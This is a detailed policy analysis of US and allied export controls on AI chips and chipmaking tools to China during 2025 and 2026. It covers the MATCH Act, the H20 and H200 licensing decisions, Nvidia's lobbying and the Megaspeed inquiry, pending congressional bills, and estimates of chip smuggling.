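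In April 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close such gaps. It would cover all immersion lithography machines and single out factories tied to companies such as SMIC, Huawei and China's large memory-chip makers. The Senate version would give allies 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to adopt comparable controls. The Commerce Department would then have to impose American controls on the companies of allies that had not done so, if diplomacy had been exhausted and delay would harm national security. The House version allows 240 days and, according to Amuse on X, bars officials from using its waiver to accept weaker allied rules.

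As introduced, the Senate bill would have required licences for repairs and updates at the named factories, under a policy of refusing them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators softened this in December, so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, rejected the compromise, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German investors' analysis. ASML earned about 28 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from servicing and upgrades worldwide.

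ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China. His argument has some independent support from Bernstein, a broker, which estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But that happened under the existing controls, and China was already subsidising its toolmakers, so the estimate doesn't show how much more a new ban would increase that share. A pseudonymous lithography specialist warned that a servicing ban could also lead Chinese owners to hand their ASML machines to a local rival, which could take them apart.

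The bill would also affect much more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs new DUV machines to make more. The bill's supporters point out that factories can use the same machines to make AI processors. Congress therefore has to decide how much disruption to ordinary chip production it will accept to slow the production of AI chips.

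The Dutch government has been unusually open about resisting the bill. By June 2026 ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short period to discuss it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In late November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to block the bill, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress to warn that the bill replaced partnership with coercion, in a letter that Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML* describes as unusual.

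On 4 December the cabinet sent its own letter. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it wrong in principle for Washington to intervene in foreign companies. He would not say whether his government might use ASML's position as leverage, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. American chipmakers can't make advanced chips without ASML's machines, so that would be a serious threat, though carrying it out would be expensive for ASML.

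The MATCH Act was not law as of 4 December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from congressional leaders to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's three groups

The Biden administration had tried to extend the chip controls to almost the whole world a week before it left office. In January 2025 it worried that Chinese companies would get computing power through third countries, and that the largest AI clusters would move to places where Washington had little influence. Under its AI Diffusion Rule, sellers would need a licence to send advanced chips to any country, unless an exemption applied. The rule sorted countries into three groups:

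| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | No national limit, subject to conditions |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates | About 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s, with more for approved data-centre operators |
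| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

Buyers in the middle group could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without the chips counting towards their country's allowance. To qualify for a general authorisation, big American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and its close partners combined, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group.

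Chip and cloud companies objected strongly. An Oracle executive and Nvidia both warned that the rule would send business to Chinese competitors. That claim was weak in the short term. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far too few to supply both China and the middle group. Microsoft asked the new Trump administration to drop the numerical limits but keep the security standards for data centres. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a lower ceiling on purchases without a licence.

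Allied governments objected instead to how countries were grouped. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group, although the EU is a single market and most of its members are NATO allies. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that unrestricted sales to the whole EU would serve American security too, and Poland's government also protested.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week to promote AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, both in the middle group.

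The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed its control on model weights, along with the exemptions and data-centre authorisations tied to the three groups. The replacement rule restored the earlier country-based licensing and added new requirements for Brazil and parts of South-East Asia. It sets no national quotas, but according to The Vanguard USA it includes a warning that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

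### Lists in Taiwan, the EU and Britain

Other governments keep their own lists. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations that may receive strategic high-tech goods only with a government permit. The American rule already covered the advanced chips that TSMC might have made for them. Taiwan's list can also cover Taiwanese materials, equipment and know-how that involve no American technology.

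The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, but each member government issues its own licences, so ASML applies to the Dutch government. The EU traditionally copied its list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which adds items only if all its members, including Russia, agree. Allied governments increasingly add items without waiting for that agreement. Britain introduced national controls on some quantum and semiconductor technologies in April 2024. In September 2024 the United States exempted exports of similar items to countries with equivalent controls. A year later the European Commission added quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and advanced computing chips to the EU list. Coordinating national controls is slower than imposing American law on foreign companies, but each government keeps control of its own licences and has less reason to resent the restrictions.

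### China's controls and their effect on Washington

China restricts the export of algorithms as well as materials. In August 2020, after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to transfer the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. That gave Beijing a say in the terms of any sale, and a deal for the American business did not close until January 2026.

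The Chinese government has also tried to keep AI companies and their staff from leaving. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Meta later agreed to buy Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with laws on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment. A company's technology may therefore still be subject to Chinese control after its headquarters move abroad.

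China's strongest leverage comes from materials. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times). In July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule on immersion machines, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after the United States expanded its chip controls, China banned most sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers and promised stricter checks on graphite.

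In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. Within weeks some carmakers had to stop production. In late May the United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government's decision that month to let Nvidia resume H20 sales was also linked to the rare-earth deal. Nvidia had been lobbying for that decision, so it's hard to say how much the deal contributed.

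On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. On 9 October China claimed control over some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, or if the makers had used certain Chinese technology. This came close to copying the American foreign direct product rule. China also required its citizens to get permission before helping rare-earth projects abroad, much as American rules restrict Americans who help Chinese chip factories. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, each government suspended its new measure for a year. China's leverage had got a recent American control suspended within weeks, though the main chip controls stayed in place.

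Washington still tightened those controls in November 2026, days before the two leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China instead extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials from 27 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, and kept the stricter graphite checks on hold too. It had also extended its pause on the broader rare-earth controls until 10 January, when the trade truce expires.

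China still restricts the materials. It bans dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). General licensing requirements also remain, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China can therefore delay individual shipments without announcing a new ban.

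Chinese researchers and foreign analysts mostly explained Beijing's restraint as a choice about timing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told NDTV (*Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*) that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls, so it had reason to protect that relationship. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on how much the new rule hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China could still escalate if the next American chip measure went further. Nine days after that report, the MATCH Act was part of the defence bill.

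## Deciding which sales to license, and the pressure from chip companies

BIS can license the sale of a chip to China even if the chip is on the control list. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit the published limits. The government agreed in July to let sales resume, asked for a share of the revenue in August, and in December let Nvidia sell China the much faster H200. Nvidia lobbied for looser rules throughout, but it sold relatively few chips under them, partly because the Chinese government also restricted purchases.

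### Refusal, review, quotas and payment

The simplest policy is to refuse almost every application. Sellers can plan around it and have little to negotiate over, but they lose the revenue from almost all sales, including harmless ones. Under case-by-case review, officials can approve sales to a carmaker and refuse sales to a weapons laboratory, provided they can find out who will actually use the chips. Companies then argue over each licence in private, so outsiders cannot respond to their arguments.

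A quota limits the damage when officials misjudge a buyer, though companies will lobby over its size. Charging the seller a share of its revenue does less for security, because the payment doesn't make the chip any less useful to a military. The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids fees for processing a licence application, so such a charge is open to legal challenge.

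### The H20 in 2025

The April 2025 letter cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended that month, for H20 stock and supplier commitments it no longer expected to use. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, had met President Trump a few days earlier. In August the government asked for 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China, and made the same arrangement with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, for a similar chip. Trump told reporters that he had first asked Huang for 20 per cent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

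The deal was worth little. At the end of July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 per cent of that is $7.5 million.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The BIS rule, published on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

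According to Financial Express (2026), the rule also capped shipments to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The cap rises with American demand, so it protects American buyers' share of the supply but doesn't limit China to an amount of computing power that officials have judged safe. Sellers also had to show that the exports would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures that included screening.

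Another condition was that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips' performance and security. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States on their way to China, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff when they did. The payment was therefore formally an import duty, not an export tax.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that this was the purpose of the tariff, based on an interview that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave under oath on 2 December 2026. The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes Meeks's account. He says that Trump personally negotiated the government's cut with Huang, that Teter warned Nvidia it had no legal way to simply hand over profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff. Meeks is a political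 opponent of the president and was summarising a closed session, but the design of the rule fits his account.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

ECRA normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the act to publish figures on chip sales to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

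Even if all of these chips were H200s, the slower of the two main models, they would still provide about 13.9 billion TPP. That is far more than the roughly 790 million the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India or Poland over three years.

Four of the approved buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the request | Added to the Pentagon list |
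|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | All | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8 per cent | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | All | June 2026 |

Together the four companies account for 31 per cent of the approvals. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The dates weaken his point somewhat. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* notes that only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales, because the Pentagon had named the other three in February but withdrew that list. The list also doesn't prohibit exports by itself. But officials had reason to know about the other three,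 and Tencent had been listed for about a year.

Licences allowed Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and AMD to sell the same number to the ride-hailing company DiDi. Officials may have been limiting how many chips each supplier could sell to each buyer. If so, a large buyer could double its allowance by ordering from both companies, as Tencent did.

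None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that very few had shipped. The Chinese government was restricting imports to encourage the use of domestic processors, and Nvidia reported those restrictions to American regulators in August. Reuters found that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

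In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China. Eastland and Ford attribute all of it to the H200, but Financial Express points out that the figure covers every licensed chip of that generation. The estimate of 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with this figure. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, and $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

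On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Nvidia gave no reason. Either Beijing's restrictions or the political trouble Nvidia was in by then could explain the decision.

### How Nvidia took part in writing the conditions

Teter's interview is also the main evidence on how officials settled the H200 conditions. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent him the proposed security conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu. The companies suggested edits, which he combined into a single position. He then presented it, at Kessler's request, on a call with several government agencies.

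In the summary's heading, the committee's Republican staff claim that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, which goes further than the testimony. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits. Regulators often ask whether buyers can meet a condition, since a condition that no buyer will accept blocks the sale. But these buyers were the companies the conditions were meant to restrain, and American critics of the sales had no comparable chance to comment on the draft.

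Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarises a Semafor report on a January call, possibly the same one, between Teter and more than a dozen officials. According to Semafor, Teter told them that he had been in a meeting with Trump and that the president wanted the matter to move quickly. Officials wanted sellers to identify a cloud company's own customers before shipping any chips, and to screen every buyer ordering more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the screening threshold to tens of thousands. BIS replied that it routinely discusses conditions with companies and that four departments approve the final versions.

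Kessler also hurried his own staff, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Unnamed officials who lost an internal argument have a reason to describe it unfavourably, but several outlets have given similar accounts.

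Two of Teter's answers suggest that the final conditions did little to control where the chips went. The committee's summary says that Chinese customers asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which press reports had linked to smuggling. Asked about this, Teter questioned whether diversion within China mattered. It matters a great deal under case-by-case review, because officials approve a particular buyer on the assumption that the chips will stay with that buyer. Meeks also says that Teter did not know of Nvidia checking on any H200 after it was delivered to China.

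### Megaspeed and the hearings

Nvidia also contacted officials who were investigating one of its customers. In 2024 the US government began looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was diverting Nvidia chips to China. In August 2025 Teter emailed the Commerce Department's investigators to ask for a meeting, saying Kessler had allowed him to contact them. They declined. When they forwarded the email to Kessler, he told them to follow the regulations, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*.

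The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* says the sequence of events does not establish that Nvidia's email caused the transfer or won Nvidia favourable treatment, although the headline implies cause and effect. But investigators worried that the contact had compromised their case, because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. The transfer may also have delayed action against Megaspeed. Other agencies had proposed putting the company on the Entity List, but Commerce did not do so until 23 November 2026.

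The investigation became a political crisis because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that American intelligence officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and reporters have been unable to reach her. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* reports that the attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned that day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed its members.

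He then testified under oath to two House committees on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He now told senators he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). His *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) maintains that Nvidia sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. His account doesn't settle whether the company obeyed the law, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable.

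Accounts differ on when Nvidia acted on its suspicions about Megaspeed. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, according to the Justice and Commerce Departments, the company put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Teter testified that he ordered the block in October. He also said that Nvidia may not have told server manufacturers that use its chips about the block, so Megaspeed could have kept buying from them. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors reached Megaspeed that November, after both dates.

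Lawmakers also tried to find out who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Huang named Teter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Meeks said that when Teter was asked the next day, he answered that "it really wasn't him" (Cyprus Mail, *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview*, 2026). Nvidia announced on 30 November, the day before Huang's interview, that it would hire a chief compliance officer, and by 3 December it had also created the post of vice president of global intelligence. BIS relies on sellers to know their customers, so if nobody senior was in charge of compliance, its licence conditions were weaker than they appeared.

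As of 4 December 2026, no court had ruled that Megaspeed diverted chips or that Nvidia broke export law. BIS can add a company to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has been involved in activities against American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found no violations.

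### The argument for selling to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China's AI market is worth $50 billion and that American companies are effectively shut out of it. Chip companies argue that revenue from China pays for research that keeps them ahead. They also say that if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, Huawei can improve its own in a protected home market and eventually compete abroad. In his House testimony, Huang accepted that security requires some limits on sales but argued that "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete and win" within them, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

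The economic part of the argument has weakened as Nvidia has grown. In its quarter to October 2026, Nvidia made $65.3 billion in profit on $115.8 billion of revenue. Licensed sales to China were about 2 per cent of that revenue, so Nvidia can pay for its research without Chinese customers. Smaller chip and equipment companies may depend on China more, so the argument can still be sound for them.

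Beijing's behaviour is the main problem for the strategic part of Nvidia's argument. China discouraged purchases of the H20 and then restricted the H200, even though Washington was willing to license both, so the Chinese government was itself protecting Huawei's market. Nvidia can answer that Beijing might have let Chinese companies keep buying if the United States had never shown that it could cut them off. That is plausible, but it is an argument against imposing the controls in 2022, and lifting them now would not make Chinese officials forget the risk.

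Beijing also didn't block all imports of American chips. It may be allowing in just enough to keep China's AI companies competitive until Huawei catches up. If so, licensed sales help Chinese developers without making them dependent for long. Supporters of controls add that China's slower progress in making AI chips shows that the restrictions work. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* nevertheless calls the point about Huawei the strongest argument against controls, and says the scandal didn't weaken it, since Huang's conduct doesn't affect whether it is correct.

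### Developers that wanted tighter controls

Some of Nvidia's customers lobbied instead for limits on chip sales to China. Anthropic was the most outspoken. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that chip controls could decide whether China matched the United States in AI. A year later he compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

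All three companies stood to gain from the bill. Microsoft and Amazon were competing for scarce chips, and the bill would have put them ahead of their Chinese rivals in the queue. Anthropic also needs chips, and its models compete with Chinese ones, some of which are free. None of the three depends on selling chips to China, so they would have lost little from a ban.

However, Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025 when it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that the loss would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This suggests that Anthropic believes at least part of its security argument, though the decision may also have helped its reputation in Washington. The disagreement between Anthropic and Nvidia was also useful to Congress, because it showed lawmakers that they could not treat Nvidia's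 view as the view of the American AI industry.

### Lobbying or trade bargaining

Both explanations fit the H20 decision of July 2025. Lutnick linked it to the rare-earth deal, but he also said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which is close to Nvidia's argument. The administration may have wanted a concession to offer Beijing and chosen H20 sales because Huang had already persuaded it that they would do the United States little harm.

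Trade bargaining explains the later steps less well. China gained nothing from the 15 per cent charge in August, which Trump negotiated with Nvidia. The trade truce was already in place when he allowed H200 sales in December, and what the US visibly got in return was again money from the seller. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which would be odd if it had bargained for them. Chinese officials may have wanted the option to buy the chips without intending to use it fully, but Huang's months of lobbying fit the evidence better.

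Critics also point to Nvidia's $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom, which Meeks says preceded the H200 approval by months. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money. The timing doesn't show that Nvidia got anything in return, and Nvidia didn't always get what it wanted. The government stopped H20 sales despite Huang's access to the president, and Trump has repeatedly opposed selling China the newer Blackwell chips.

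Worries about trade seem to have had more effect on enforcement. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action against suspected diversion at three meetings in 2026 while Lutnick delayed it. At the last meeting, on 5 November, Lutnick warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several other cabinet members disagreed with him. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. The department announced its rule on remote access 11 days after the November meeting and listed Megaspeed a week later. By early December China had not retaliated with new trade restrictions.

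### Bills to take the decision away from the Commerce Department

Congress first tried to limit these sales through the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. In late 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got the act removed from the annual defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies first. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat a bill that would have required this. Eastland reports that Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill.

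Its successor is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the bill as introduced would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before granting certain licences, and Congress could block a sale by joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so the procedure would rarely stop a sale the president wanted. Congress would at least learn of large approvals before the chips left.

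The later version is stronger because it bans some sales outright. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent. The later version also limits remote access. As Eastland describes the ban, the H200 would fall below its threshold, so BIS could keep licensing that chip case by case. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised the defence-bill measures as "Don't send chips to China", which is broader than the ban Eastland describes.

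Tim Scott cleared AI OVERWATCH for the defence bill on 3 December, alongside the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips. None of the three was law as of 4 December 2026. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, had urged lawmakers to leave such measures out, arguing that they would harm the American chip industry. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Meeks, who is due to lead the House committee, plans to call Lutnick and other officials who handled the sales.

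## Catching smuggling and rented computing power

Chinese companies have also obtained restricted computing power without anyone applying to BIS for a licence. Smugglers have sent chips to China through third countries, and data centres outside China have rented chips to Chinese customers. Smuggling was always illegal, but much of the industry thought renting was legal until BIS issued a rule against large rentals in November 2026.

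### What officials can see

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a permitted country orders servers and says it will use them there, but the servers later end up in China. The paperwork for the first sale may be in order, so officials have to find out what happened to the servers afterwards.

Export declarations list the buyer, destination and value of goods, but they are a poor guide to trade in AI chips because customs codes largely group AI servers with other computers. Company accounts can also be misleading. Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore in the year to January 2025 because customers received invoices there, but it told investors that goods shipped there made up less than 2 per cent. A sudden rise in a country's purchases is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone is smuggling.

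Officials can visit the buyer. BIS completes more than 1,000 of these end-use checks a year across all kinds of controlled products. A check shows whether the machines are there on the day of the visit. In China, BIS depends on the commerce ministry to arrange the visit.

Manufacturers have information that governments lack, such as each chip's serial number and any repair requests from countries where the machine shouldn't be. But a company that reports a suspicious customer may lose the sale and attract questions about its own conduct. Insiders can be better sources, as the Toshiba case showed. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had also gathered their own evidence by hiding tracking devices in some shipments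 of AI servers.

BIS is small for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 to license and police all dual-use exports from the United States, which exports about $2 trillion of goods a year. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia took in as much revenue as that BIS budget in less than four hours, on average. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, and one of them covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

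### Prosecutions and penalties

The Justice Department and BIS announced these cases in 2025 and 2026. The last column gives the position at the time of the announcement.

| Announced | Defendant | Goods | Sum | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cadence, a chip-design software company | Design tools for a Chinese military university | More than $140 million in penalties | Agreed to plead guilty |
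| August 2025 | Two people in California | H100s and other Nvidia chips | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Charged |
| November 2025 | Four people in Florida, Alabama and California | 400 A100s exported; shipments of H100s and H200s stopped | $3.9 million received from China | Indicted |
| December 2025 | Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global, in Texas | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Both had pleaded guilty in October |
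| February 2026 | Applied Materials, a toolmaker | Chipmaking equipment for SMIC | About $252 million penalty | Settled with BIS |
| March 2026 | Three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro | Servers with restricted Nvidia chips | At least $510 million of servers diverted within a few weeks of 2025 | Charged |

The two large penalties concerned tools that companies had exported years earlier. An established company has good reason to settle because it has a reputation to protect and American assets that the government can seize. A trader who sets up a small firm to move chips has less to lose financially, and the main threat is prison, for up to 20 years if the violation of export controls was wilful.

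Prosecutors made the Hsu case public on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. They were describing the chips as a danger to national security while the president was preparing to allow legal sales of the same model. The two decisions are legally consistent, because Hsu had no licence, but defence lawyers in later cases will probably mention the timing when they argue for short sentences.

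These cases give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, since they include only the people investigators caught. They are also a poor guide to trends, because a rise in cases could mean more smuggling or better policing.

### How many chips reached China

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published the best-known estimate in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports of individual deals, so the weakest part of the estimate is its allowance for deals that no reporter discovered, which is why the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom.

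The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in the three months after the April restrictions on the H20. It based this figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. At about $60,000 a chip, roughly what Chinese buyers were paying for the newest models inside servers, this would be about 17,000 chips. The estimate is weakest in assuming that the contracts led to deliveries, because sellers in an illegal market may advertise stock they don't have.

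That same month, Bloomberg examined investment approvals and company filings for data centres in western China and found plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The plans are weak evidence of deliveries, because a developer may list the best chips to win official approval. American officials whom Bloomberg consulted thought that about 25,000 restricted chips were in the whole country, but their estimate is uncertain because they had limited access to Chinese data centres.

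Grunewald and Fist estimated a year's imports, the Financial Times estimated a quarter's, and the officials cited by Bloomberg estimated the total in the country at one time. Even so, the estimates of 140,000 chips arriving in 2024 and 25,000 in the country in mid-2025 can't both be right unless most of the chips were of kinds that the officials didn't count.

The Super Micro indictment supports the higher estimates, if prosecutors can prove it. They allege that one channel diverted $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. That is half the minimum the Financial Times found for all of China over three months, and the two periods overlap. Either this channel dominated the trade or the true total was well above the newspaper's minimum. Nobody has published a count based on directly inspecting chips in China, so an estimate near 100,000 chips a year is plausible but could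 be several times too high or too low.

### How a chip can show where it is

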